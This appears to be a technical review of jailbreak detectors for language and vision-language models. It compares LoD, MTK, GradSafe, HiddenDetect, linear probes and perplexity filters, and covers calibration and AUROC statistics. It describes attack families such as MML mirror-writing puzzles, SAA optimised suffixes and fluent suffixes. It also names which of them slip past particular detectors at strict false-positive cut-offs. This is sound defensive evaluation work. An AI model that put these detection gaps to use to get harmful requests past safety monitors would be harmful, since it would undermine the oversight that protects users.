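LoD has the highest AUROC on every attack except MML, where GradSafe does better on all three models. No other method is consistently good. On LLaVA, GradSafe's AUROC was only 0.035 against UMK, and HiddenDetect's was 0.327 against MML.

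Some results for the detectors compared with LoD are also unstable. When Liang and colleagues repeated the test with many more attacks, GradSafe's AUROC against FC-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.959 to 0.604, far more than sampling error would explain. LoD's results changed by at most 0.023.

### The attack that looks like a puzzle

An MML prompt is disguised as a request for help with a video game. The image contains a harmful request in mirror writing, and the text gives the same words in scrambled order. The model must reconstruct the request and then write matching content. Liang and colleagues suggest that this disguise makes the input look less unsafe inside the model. They also show an example on LLaVA in which a harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

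LoD caught none of the MML attacks at a 1% FPR on any of the three models, despite AUROCs of up to 0.965, because MML scores lie in a narrow range. MTK had the same problem with SAA prompts.

How well LoD detects MML depends on which normal inputs are used in the test. The table uses MM-Vet2, a varied set of questions about images. An October 2025 version of the work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses SEED-Bench questions in its main test. There, LoD's AUROC against MML was 1.000 on all three models, and its mean over five attacks was 0.9999. On LLaVA, the average anomaly score was 0.01 for SEED-Bench questions, 0.11 for MM-Vet2 questions and 0.48 for MML attacks. Both tests used the same attacks, but SEED-Bench questions were much easier to tell apart from them.

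LoD's training data raises the problem that Fomin describes. GQA is entirely safe and AdvBench entirely harmful, so LoD's first stage could learn to tell the two datasets apart instead of detecting harm. High accuracy on validation data from the same two sources doesn't rule this out. More reassuringly, LoD also gave low scores to benign university-level questions in art, computer science and mathematics, which look little like GQA. On LLaVA, average scores were between 0.03 and 0.11 for these questions and between 0.48 and 0.90 for the six attacks.

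### How far labelled attacks help

The October version also compares against a trained detector, GradSafe-Adapt, which learns from labelled ToxicChat prompts. Its LLaVA results are identical to the untrained GradSafe's, probably because of a copying error, so only the results for the other two models are informative. Training raised the mean AUROC over five attacks from 0.755 to 0.892 on CogVLM but lowered it from 0.953 to 0.854 on Qwen2.5-VL. The drop was entirely due to JOOD, where the AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.357. ToxicChat contains no image attacks, so these results are little evidence of how a detector trained on jailbreaks like those in the test would perform.

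LoD itself relies on labelled data, because its anomaly detection worked only after a first stage had used labelled harmful requests to identify the relevant differences. When Liang and colleagues removed that stage and applied the autoencoder directly to the activations, the mean AUROC was between 0.151 and 0.483, worse than chance on every model.

Adding harmful requests to the second stage had mixed effects. In this variant, the autoencoder also learned to restore AdvBench requests badly. The AUROC against MML improved on all three models, for example from 0.880 to 0.991 on CogVLM, which would have been hard to predict because MML heavily disguises its requests. The AUROC against JOOD fell on all three, by 9 points on Qwen2.5-VL. The mean over six attacks rose by 0.3 points on LLaVA and 0.1 on CogVLM, but fell by 1.0 on Qwen2.5-VL.

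Fomin provides the clearest evidence that labelled examples help when new attacks resemble them. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests and produce similar activations. Accuracy on this category was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing from the training data. Datasets in the same category are not always similar enough to help with one another, however. Leaving out all jailbreak datasets together, or all indirect injection datasets, lowered accuracy by only about one point more than leaving them out one at a time. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out.

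The results of Hawkins and colleagues point in the same direction, since the most distinct type of jailbreak had the most misses. But the difference between 4% and 8% is weak evidence with only five types and no measure of spread.

An engineer choosing between the two approaches still lacks a direct comparison. This would mean training a classifier on five of the six image attacks, testing it on the sixth, and comparing the result with LoD's. LoD's high AUROCs show that a detector can do well without attack examples, but not that it does better than one trained on a varied set of them.

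## Jailbreak detectors when the reference and calibration data change

The tests of LoD did not include another detector trained on the same data. Tehabsim and colleagues make this kind of comparison between two of their detectors, MTK and the linear probe, which use the same 1,600 labelled prompts. These prompts include no jailbreaks, so every attack in the test comes from a held-out source.

They also ran GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a perplexity score. The language models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all open, from 2023 and 2024, and with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Besides SAA, the twelve attack families include nanoGCG, which also adds an optimised suffix to a request; Zulu, which translates the request; AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates; and DrAttack, which splits a request into parts. Three families, all called PAP, rephrase requests persuasively. The attackers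 in this test use published jailbreaks and don't adapt them to the detector.

### A score that depends on reference data

Tehabsim and colleagues write the score of a prompt x as s(x; R), where R is the reference data. For an allowed false-positive rate α, they set the cut-off τ_α(R, C) to the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on the calibration data C. The score and the cut-off both depend on R, so a new reference set can change both at the same time.

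The five detectors range from a fixed rule to a trained classifier:

| Detector | Reference data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity | None | How improbable the strangest stretch of text is |
| HiddenDetect | A direction in the activations that represents refusal | Similarity to that direction |
| GradSafe | Safe and unsafe prompts | Similarity of gradients |
| MTK | 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts | Ranks of the nearest prompts, then an isolation forest |
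| Linear probe | The same 1,600 prompts | Logistic regression |

*GradSafe* uses labelled prompts but has no trained weights of its own. It pairs each prompt with a compliant answer and computes the gradient of the language model's loss. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreak prompts produce similar gradients on certain parameters, while safe prompts produce different ones.

MTK is harder to classify. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, call its 1,600 reference prompts "anchors". At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts the anchors by their distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the k nearest benign ones. If m_j malicious anchors are closer than the j-th nearest benign anchor, this average is

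r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ m_j

Suppose k = 3 and the nearest anchors are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign. The benign anchors are in positions 1, 3 and 6, so their mean position is r = 3.33. If the three nearest anchors were all benign, r would be 2. MTK uses k = 10, so the minimum r is 5.5.

The values of r at all layers form the prompt's trajectory. An isolation forest, fitted only to benign trajectories, scores how unusual a trajectory is. It splits the data at random until each point is alone, and unusual points tend to need fewer splits. MTK therefore resembles LoD in using labelled harmful requests to help define the measurements, but only normal data to define what counts as unusual.

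Zhang and colleagues say they drew the malicious anchors evenly from three datasets. Tehabsim and colleagues report that in the released code, 600 of the 800 anchors come from one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, and another 100 come from AdvBench. AdvBench also supplied the requests behind the jailbreaks that Zhang and colleagues generated, so some attacks may disguise a request that is already among the anchors.

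### Cut-offs from curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues first set each cut-off for a 5% FPR on 200 of Dolly's curated prompts, then measured the FPR on 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat (%):

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
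| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

MTK raised between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many false alarms as intended. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the budget.

Chance explains a small part of the excess. If new prompts come from the same distribution as the n calibration prompts, a new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible places in the ranking. When m calibration scores exceed the cut-off, the expected FPR is (m + 1)/(n + 1), or 11/201 = 5.5% here. The actual rate varies around this value, and Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance would normally produce a rate of at most about 9%. Sixteen of the twenty rates in the table are higher than that.

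The main cause is that Dolly prompts differ from what users write. MTK and the probe give Dolly prompts lower scores, so the cut-off is too low for real traffic. Dolly supplies 300 of the 800 benign anchors, which probably lowers these two detectors' scores for the other Dolly prompts even further. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded the false-positive budget on every model, so the shared source can't be the whole explanation.

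The small calibration set doesn't explain the high FPR with Dolly either, because MTK's FPR was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. They also repeated the test on WildChat, another collection of real user prompts, and 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the FPR budget. WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so some of these false alarms could be real attacks, but removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

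A cut-off that is too low also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. GradSafe on Mistral caught 75.4% of attacks with the cut-off set on Dolly but 35.0% with one set on ToxicChat. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK on Llama-2 caught 95% of nanoGCG attacks at a 5% FPR on Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues, who had only 42 of these attacks, got 92.9% with their own Dolly cut-off and 42.9% with one set on ToxicChat.

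In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi criticizes production jailbreak detectors for offering no cut-off with a guaranteed false-positive rate. He derives a guarantee by assuming that harmless paraphrases of a prompt are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The formula (m + 1)/(n + 1) relies on the same kind of assumption, and calibrating on Dolly before deploying to real users violates it.

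### Ranking attacks highly without catching them

Calibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but with this calibration MTK missed many attack prompts. On Llama-3, for example, it caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts, even though its AUROC against SAA was 0.918.

The SAA results on Llama-2, where a rise in the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the catch from 11.4% to 100%, make it possible to reconstruct roughly how the scores are distributed:

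| Range of scores | Benign prompts | SAA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 27 | 57 |
| Just below the cut-off | 11 | 443 |
| Lower still | 462 | 0 |

Most benign scores are low, with a thin tail of high scores. The SAA scores form a narrow peak inside that tail, and the cut-off is just above most of that peak.

Every SAA prompt scores higher than the 462 benign prompts in the bottom row, which are 92.4% of all benign prompts. These counts limit the AUROC to between 0.927 and 0.952, depending on the order of the prompts within the other two rows. The measured value is 0.942.

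If the benign and SAA scores followed Gaussian distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 would catch about 73% of SAA attacks at the same FPR. On Llama-3, it would catch about 55%, but it actually caught 0.2%. An engineer who assumes Gaussian scores when interpreting an AUROC could therefore be badly wrong about a single attack family.

The released SAA prompts share one underlying request, so the narrow peak could have been an artefact of that data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by applying the SAA template and suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK still detected only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Removing the suffix raised the detection rate to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna. They did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, so the experiment does not show whether the attacks would succeed.

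MTK's ranks suggest why SAA is hard to detect. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts have fewer malicious anchors among their nearest neighbours than benign prompts do, so they are unusual because they look too benign. The isolation forest can detect this, since it responds to deviations in either direction, but r can't fall below 5.5, which may keep SAA prompts from scoring higher than the most unusual benign ones.

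Other families cause similar problems on other models. MTK's AUROC against Zulu on Llama-2 was 0.902, but it caught only 3.4% of the prompts. Against AutoDAN, it caught 95.6% on Llama-3 but 10.8% on Mistral, where its AUROC was still 0.925. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a catch rate below 20%. They found at least one such family in 11 of the 16 combinations of model-internal detector and language model, and in nine when SAA was excluded.

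### MTK against the linear probe

The next table compares MTK with the linear probe. Each cell gives MTK's result first and the probe's second, averaged over the twelve attack families, with cut-offs from ToxicChat:

| Model | Mean AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR (%) | Caught at 5% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 / 0.950 | 12.5 / 36.3 | 57.0 / 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 / 0.938 | 17.4 / 41.6 | 74.2 / 68.3 |
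| Mistral | 0.943 / 0.881 | 16.0 / 28.6 | 60.8 / 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 0.912 / 0.889 | 36.9 / 18.8 | 55.4 / 40.3 |

The probe does better than MTK on every measure for Llama-2, but worse on every measure for Vicuna. For Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK has the higher AUROC and detects more jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate, but the probe detects far more at 1%.

AUROC barely reflects the probe's advantage on Llama-3 because FPRs up to 1% take up only a hundredth of the graph's width. A 24-point lead over that whole range would add only 0.24 × 0.01 = 0.0024 to the probe's AUROC. MTK can gain more than that at higher FPRs.

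The 1% cut-offs are imprecise because only about ten calibration prompts lie above each one. On Vicuna, MTK's cut-off flagged ten of the 500 benign prompts and the probe's flagged six, so some of MTK's lead there may come from a looser cut-off.

Both detectors use the same labelled prompts, so they differ mainly in how they turn those prompts into a score. The probe learns which direction in the activations leads from benign to malicious prompts. MTK keeps only the ranks of the distances and scores any departure from the benign pattern as suspicious. This could hurt it at a strict cut-off if many harmless prompts are also unusual. The probe is weak against attacks that don't lie in the direction it learned. At a 1% FPR, the probe caught no SAA prompts on any model, and MTK caught at most 0.4%.

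None of the four model-internal detectors averaged more than the probe's 41.6% at a 1% FPR. But Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect, and also had to adapt GradSafe on three of the models.

GradSafe's AUROC can depend heavily on how it is adapted. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.012 for GradSafe against SAA on Vicuna, while Tehabsim and colleagues measured 0.930. Their results also differ widely on Llama-3 and Mistral. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues used GradSafe's official configuration and measured a mean AUROC of 0.937, about the same as MTK's. Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.813 for GradSafe and 0.940 for MTK, though over a slightly different set of attacks. Part of MTK's published lead may therefore come from how Zhang and colleagues ran the competing detectors.

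The catch rates measure how many attack prompts a detector flags, not how much harm it prevents. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Redrawing the reference bank

Zhang and colleagues published one random seed for each language model. The seed determines which prompts become anchors, which attacks enter the test, and how the isolation forest splits the data. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the evaluation with seeds 0 to 49, plus the published seed when it fell outside that range.

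The published seed had the highest mean AUROC on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and the second-highest on Llama-2. If Zhang and colleagues had picked the seeds without regard to performance, the chance of ranking this high on all four models would be about one in three million. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen. The published results are near the top of what MTK achieves, so a new installation with another seed would probably do slightly worse.

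The mean AUROC varied little between seeds, but the share of prompts caught in individual families varied a lot. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the published seed, but across the 50 seeds the share caught ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. In every run on every model, MTK caught less than 20% of at least one family with 50 or more prompts.

To isolate the effect of the anchors, Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference bank and kept the test prompts and the forest's random choices fixed. The detection rate for SAA on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100%. But the variation between banks was not consistently larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, so the anchors are not the main source of uncertainty in every case.

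Zhang and colleagues tested different reference banks on Llama-2. With malicious anchors from SafeRLHF, the AUROC was 0.929 when the benign anchors came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. This 11-point difference is larger than many differences between detectors, although the researchers describe the performance as consistently strong.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors. The mean AUROC over three attacks rose from 0.838 with 200 anchors per class to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600. More anchors did not improve on the default setting, although they describe the effect as a marginal gain.

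Even a few faulty anchors can affect the ranking. Three entries in the published Llama-2 bank are formatting artefacts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and they often rank close to SAA prompts. Over 50 draws, the AUROC against SAA tended to rise with the number of these artefacts in the bank (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. The artefacts had little effect on the share of attacks caught at a 5% FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this mechanism only on Llama-2.

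### Replacing anchors to catch SAA

If a detector misses an attack family, one remedy is to add examples of it to the reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 PKU-SafeRLHF anchors with prompts in the form of SAA attacks, none taken from the test. As a control, they replaced the same anchors with other PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. After each change, they refitted the forest and reset the cut-off for a 5% FPR.

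In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of SAA prompts caught and the second is the mean for the other eleven families. All results are averages over three banks:

| Anchors replaced with | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original bank) | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 43.8 / 47.2 | 1.1 / 56.3 |
| Ordinary PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | 0.0 / 55.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 0.9 / 55.9 |
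| SAA-shaped prompts | 70.6 / 56.4 | 100 / 72.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 | 100 / 49.2 |

The remedy worked on three of the four models. The control had almost no effect on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the improvement on those two must come from the form of the new anchors. But detection of the other families fell by about 6 points on Llama-3 and 7 on Vicuna.

On Mistral, the same change made MTK catch fewer SAA prompts and lowered its mean catch rate for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. That rate was also low with two variations on the SAA-shaped anchors (12.0% and 13.8%), so the result doesn't depend on one version of the prompts. Mistral was already the only model whose SAA prompts had more malicious anchors nearby than its benign prompts did, but this doesn't explain such a large loss.

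Side effects like these are likely when the FPR is fixed. If new anchors raise the scores of some benign prompts, the cut-off has to rise to keep the FPR at 5%. Any attack whose score hasn't risen as much is then more likely to fall below the cut-off.

With SAA-shaped anchors in the bank, SAA is no longer a held-out source, so the 100% on Llama-3 is comparable to Lee and Kang's "reported" results, not their held-out ones. As with tuning ODIN, choosing anchors to match a known attack ties the detector to that attack. An engineer who adds anchors after each new jailbreak would need to retest all earlier families each time.

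### Perplexity with a cut-off and with a classifier

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a prompt of t tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Optimised suffixes often look like gibberish, so they tend to have high perplexity. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared a simple perplexity cut-off with a small trained classifier for detecting attacks. They computed perplexity with GPT-2 for 1,407 machine-generated suffix attacks, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. The classifier was LightGBM, a collection of decision trees, whose only inputs were perplexity and the number of tokens.

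They reported F2, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught and gives more weight to the latter:

F2 = 5 · precision · TPR / (4 · precision + TPR)

| Detector | F2, all attacks (%) | F2, without human-written jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2 | 99.1 |

Prompt length helps because the suffix attacks are long, while many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are short. In a short prompt, a few unusual words, some code or a phrase in another language can dominate the average. With a single cut-off on perplexity, an engineer must choose between missing attacks and flagging these harmless prompts. The classifier can accept high perplexity in a short prompt and reject it in a long one.

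The classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, although its training data included examples of both. Human-written jailbreaks are ordinary prose, so neither of the classifier's inputs distinguishes them from normal prompts. The suffix attacks in the training and test data came from the same generator and the same 67 harmful requests. The comparison therefore shows that a trained classifier can use perplexity better than a cut-off can on a known attack, but not that this advantage would carry over to a new one.

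Perplexity filters also gave an early example of a threshold that didn't transfer. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so that none of them would be flagged. They tested a plain filter and a windowed one, which divides the prompt into pieces of ten tokens and flags it if any piece's perplexity is too high. Both stopped nearly all the suffix attacks. But on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of prompts across five language models, and the windowed filter 8.9%. With Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16.2%.

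Tehabsim and colleagues found that windowed perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.574 on Llama-2, compared with 0.935 for MTK. At a nominal 1% FPR, however, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK (17.1% versus 12.5%) and raised fewer false alarms. At this threshold, it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and about a quarter of them on Vicuna. Because SAA is one of twelve attack families, catching all of it contributed 8.3 of the 17.1 percentage points on Llama-2.

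Perplexity could therefore complement MTK or the probe, both of which miss SAA at a 1% FPR. If a system flags a prompt whenever either detector does, its FPR is at most the sum of the two separate rates. To keep the total within 1%, an engineer could set each detector to a 0.5% FPR, though both would then catch fewer attacks from some families.

This would help less against attacks that read like ordinary text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity cut-off worked extremely well against the unreadable text produced by Beam Search, but poorly against the readable text produced by Actor Critic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that prompts with fluent suffixes can match normal prompts in overall perplexity. Windowed perplexity may still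 jump in places, but a single jump doesn't prove that an attacker has added a suffix. Their detector measures the language model's uncertainty about each successive token and looks for a sustained rise.

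## Averaging AUROC and judging differences between attack sources

Tehabsim and colleagues average AUROC equally over twelve jailbreak families, so the 42 nanoGCG prompts count as much as the 500 SAA prompts. Weighting by the number of prompts would give SAA about twelve times as much influence as nanoGCG. Both methods are legitimate, but the first measures average performance across attack families and the second across prompts, so they can rank detectors differently.

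### Five summaries and their questions

| Summary | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Macro average | Plain mean of the AUROCs | How well does the detector rank inputs from a typical source on the list? |
| Size-weighted mean | Mean weighted by the number of unusual inputs | How well does it rank a typical unusual input in the collection? |
| Pooled AUROC | One AUROC from all the scores together | How well would one score rank mixed traffic from all the datasets? |
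| Worst case | Lowest AUROC of any source | How bad is the ranking if the attacker chooses the source? |
| Mean rank | Rank the detectors on each source, then average the ranks | How consistently does the detector beat these particular rivals? |

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on a family of 500 attacks and 0.60 on a family of 50, its macro average is 0.775, its size-weighted mean is 0.918 and its worst case is 0.60.

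Even a "macro average" can be computed in more than one way. For ordinary outliers, Gursoy and Mansard follow a common benchmark convention. They average the AUROCs for two datasets close to ImageNet, average those for three more distant datasets, and then take the mean of the two results. Each close dataset therefore counts for a quarter, and each distant one for a sixth. On ResNet-50, the standard energy score averages 82.7% under this convention, and ViM, a detector that combines the logits with unusual feature directions, averages 82.4%. A plain mean of the same five AUROCs puts ViM ahead, by 84.4% to 84.0%.

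The worst-case AUROC tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy results. If ten sources all had a true AUROC of 0.95, with independent errors of 0.7 points each, the lowest result would average about 0.939. With errors of 3.5 points, it would average about 0.90. Small attack families have larger errors, so they are more likely than large ones to look like a detector's weak point.

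Mean rank doesn't reflect the size of the AUROC differences, and it depends on which other detectors are in the comparison. Suppose detector A beats B on two sources and loses on a third. A's mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then add two detectors that are worse than both on the first two sources but fall between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1. B now has the better mean rank, at 1.67 against 2, although neither detector's AUROCs have changed.

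### When pooling is harmless

Pooling is simple if all attack sources share one set of normal inputs and one score. Let source j have n_j unusual inputs and an AUROC of A_j, let n be the total number of unusual inputs, and let m be the number of normal ones. Write h(u, x) = 1 if the unusual input u outscores the normal input x, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. The pooled AUROC is then

A_pooled = (1/(n m)) Σ_j Σ_{u in source j} Σ_x h(u, x)

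By definition, the two inner sums add up to n_j m A_j. Therefore

A_pooled = Σ_j (n_j / n) A_j

which is the size-weighted mean. In the example with 500 and 50 attacks, the pooled AUROC would be exactly 0.918.

The same argument applies if the normal inputs fall into groups and the unusual ones stay the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested detectors separately against the normal images that a classifier got right and those it got wrong. For the maximum softmax probability, the mean AUROC was 90.7% with the correctly classified images and 67.7% with the others. A normal set with more misclassified images would therefore lower the overall AUROC for the same detector. If half of the images were misclassified, the two figures would average 79.2%. For KNN, which measures distance to training images, the figures were closer, at 89.1% and 84.0%.

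Pooling across different reference sets is riskier. Suppose a detector built on one reference set scores a normal input at 0.1 and an unusual one at 0.9. A second detector, built on another reference set, scores a normal input at 10.1 and an unusual one at 10.9. Each has an AUROC of 1.0. Pooling creates four pairs:

| Unusual input | Normal input | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
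| 0.9 | 10.1 | No |
| 10.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 10.9 | 10.1 | Yes |

The pooled AUROC is 0.75, which reflects a real problem if both detectors must share one cut-off. But if each detector has its own cut-off, the scores 0.9 and 10.1 are never compared with each other, and the problem doesn't arise.

Pooling can also make useless detectors look good. For example, one dataset might have 90 normal and 10 unusual inputs with random scores near 0, and another might have 10 normal and 90 unusual inputs with random scores near 10. The AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset. When the datasets are pooled, 81% of the pairs compare an unusual input from the second dataset with a normal one from the first, and all of these are in the right order. Another 18% of the pairs come from within one dataset and count for half on average. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, which is above 0.5 only because the scores separate the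 two datasets.

An engineer can make scores more comparable by replacing each with its percentile among the normal calibration scores for the same reference set. This changes the detector, so the deployed system must also convert scores to percentiles, which requires identifying the reference set that applies to each new input.

### The sampling error of one AUROC

An AUROC from a finite test is an estimate, and another sample of inputs would give a slightly different value. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper includes a formula for its standard error, the typical size of this variation. With n_u unusual and n_n normal inputs and an AUROC of A,

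SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_u − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_u n_n)

Q₁ is the probability that two random unusual inputs both outscore the same normal one, and Q₂ is the probability that one unusual input outscores two random normal ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, both depend only on A:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.95 with 500 inputs on each side, A² is 0.9025, Q₁ is 0.9048 and Q₂ is 0.9256. The numerator is 0.05 + 1.13 + 11.55 = 12.72. Dividing by 250,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0071, or about 0.7 points.

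An AUROC of 0.949 measured on 19 attacks and 500 normal prompts has a standard error of 0.035. Using 5,000 normal prompts would barely change this, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having so few attacks. An interval of two standard errors either side would extend past 1.0, the highest possible AUROC. Computing the interval on the scale log(A/(1 − A)), where A is the AUROC, avoids this and gives a range of about 0.82 to 0.99, which covers both a mediocre detector and an excellent one.

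The formula never looks at the scores themselves. DeLong's method, published in 1988, does. It gives each unusual input a value v(u), the share of normal inputs that it outscores, and each normal input a value v(x), the share of unusual inputs that outscore it. The mean of either set of values is the AUROC, and

SE² = variance of v(u) / n_u + variance of v(x) / n_n

In the opening example of eight inputs, the unusual inputs have the values 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, and the normal inputs have the same four values in a different order. Each set has a variance of 0.0573, so the AUROC of 0.81 has a standard error of 0.17. Eight inputs are far too few to measure AUROC reliably.

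Hanley and McNeil's formula and DeLong's method can give different standard errors when the scores have an unusual distribution. MTK's scores for SAA prompts on Llama-2 form a narrow peak inside the upper tail of the benign scores. For the AUROC of 0.942, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points, mostly from the attacks. DeLong's method, applied to the reconstructed counts, gives about 1.0 point, nearly all from the benign prompts. Collecting more SAA prompts like these would hardly reduce the standard error, because the result depends on the few high-scoring benign prompts.

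When an AUROC is 1.000, as it was for Johnston and colleagues' detectors on several arithmetic tasks, its estimated standard error is zero, and resampling the data also gives zero. Neither method can therefore measure the uncertainty in a perfect result. A rough alternative is to treat the cut-off as fixed and count misses. If a detector misses none of 100 unusual inputs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

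A catch rate needs its own error estimate. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues quote a bound from Hoeffding's inequality that applies to any average of right and wrong decisions. With probability 1 − δ, the measured rate is within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one. For δ = 0.05, this is 6 points with 500 attacks and 21 points with the 42 nanoGCG prompts. The bound is cautious and the usual binomial interval is narrower, but even that is about 15 points either side for MTK's 42.9% catch rate on nanoGCG. Both treat the cut-off as fixed, so neither allows for the error in calibrating it.

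### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

If two detectors score the same inputs, their errors tend to go up and down together. A sample with many easy attacks raises both AUROCs, and this luck cancels when one is subtracted from the other. DeLong's paired test makes use of this by taking the difference between the detectors' values for each input, then computing

SE² = variance of the differences over unusual inputs / n_u + variance of the differences over normal inputs / n_n

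The lead divided by this standard error gives a z-value. Beyond about 2 in either direction, the lead is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a second detector scores the eight inputs as the first did, except that the unusual input that scored 0.3 now scores 0.05. Its AUROC is 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the first. The standard error of the difference is 0.30 if we treat the two results as independent and 0.14 if we use the paired formula. The difference is 0.125, so even with the smaller standard error z is 0.9, and there is still no good evidence that the first detector is better.

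The bootstrap is another way to estimate the uncertainty in one detector's AUROC lead over another. A program resamples the normal inputs with replacement, does the same for the unusual inputs, and recomputes both detectors' AUROCs on the same resampled inputs. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences between the two AUROCs forms an interval for the lead. The bootstrap also works for worst cases, mean ranks and catch rates, which DeLong's formula doesn't cover.

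Related inputs should stay together in these draws. The released SAA prompts share one underlying request, so 500 of them provide much less evidence about SAA in general than 500 attacks with different requests would. For image attacks, the natural unit to draw is the original image with all of its attacked versions. Otherwise, ten attacks on one photograph count as ten separate photographs.

When attacks share one normal set, the error from the normal inputs largely cancels in the difference between two attacks' AUROCs, but it doesn't average out in the mean over many attacks. For ten families of 500 attacks, each family with an AUROC of 0.95, dividing the single-family standard error of 0.71 points by √10 would give 0.23 points for the mean. With one shared set of 500 normal inputs, the standard error is 0.30 points if the families have similar scores. Only a larger normal set could bring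 it below 0.21, however many families were added.

### Separating noise from real differences

A detector's AUROC varies between attacks for several reasons, which a simple model adds together:

measured AUROC = overall level + attack source + reference draw + random seed + sampling error

Rerunning the detector with only the seeds changed shows their effect. Redrawing only the reference data, as Tehabsim and colleagues did with MTK's anchors, shows the effect of that choice. DeLong's method or the bootstrap estimates the sampling error. Any variation between attacks that isn't explained by seeds, reference data or sampling error is probably a real difference between the attacks.

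Cochran's Q, a standard test of heterogeneity, checks whether such differences exist. With k sources,

Q = Σ_j (A_j − Ā)² / SE_j²

where Ā is the mean weighted by 1/SE_j². If all sources had the same true AUROC, Q would average k − 1 and follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose three attacks have AUROCs of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. With 19 attacks each and a standard error of 3.5 points, Q is 1.5, well below the 5% limit of 6.0, so the differences could easily be noise. With 500 attacks each and a standard error of 0.7 points, Q is 37 and the differences are clearly real.

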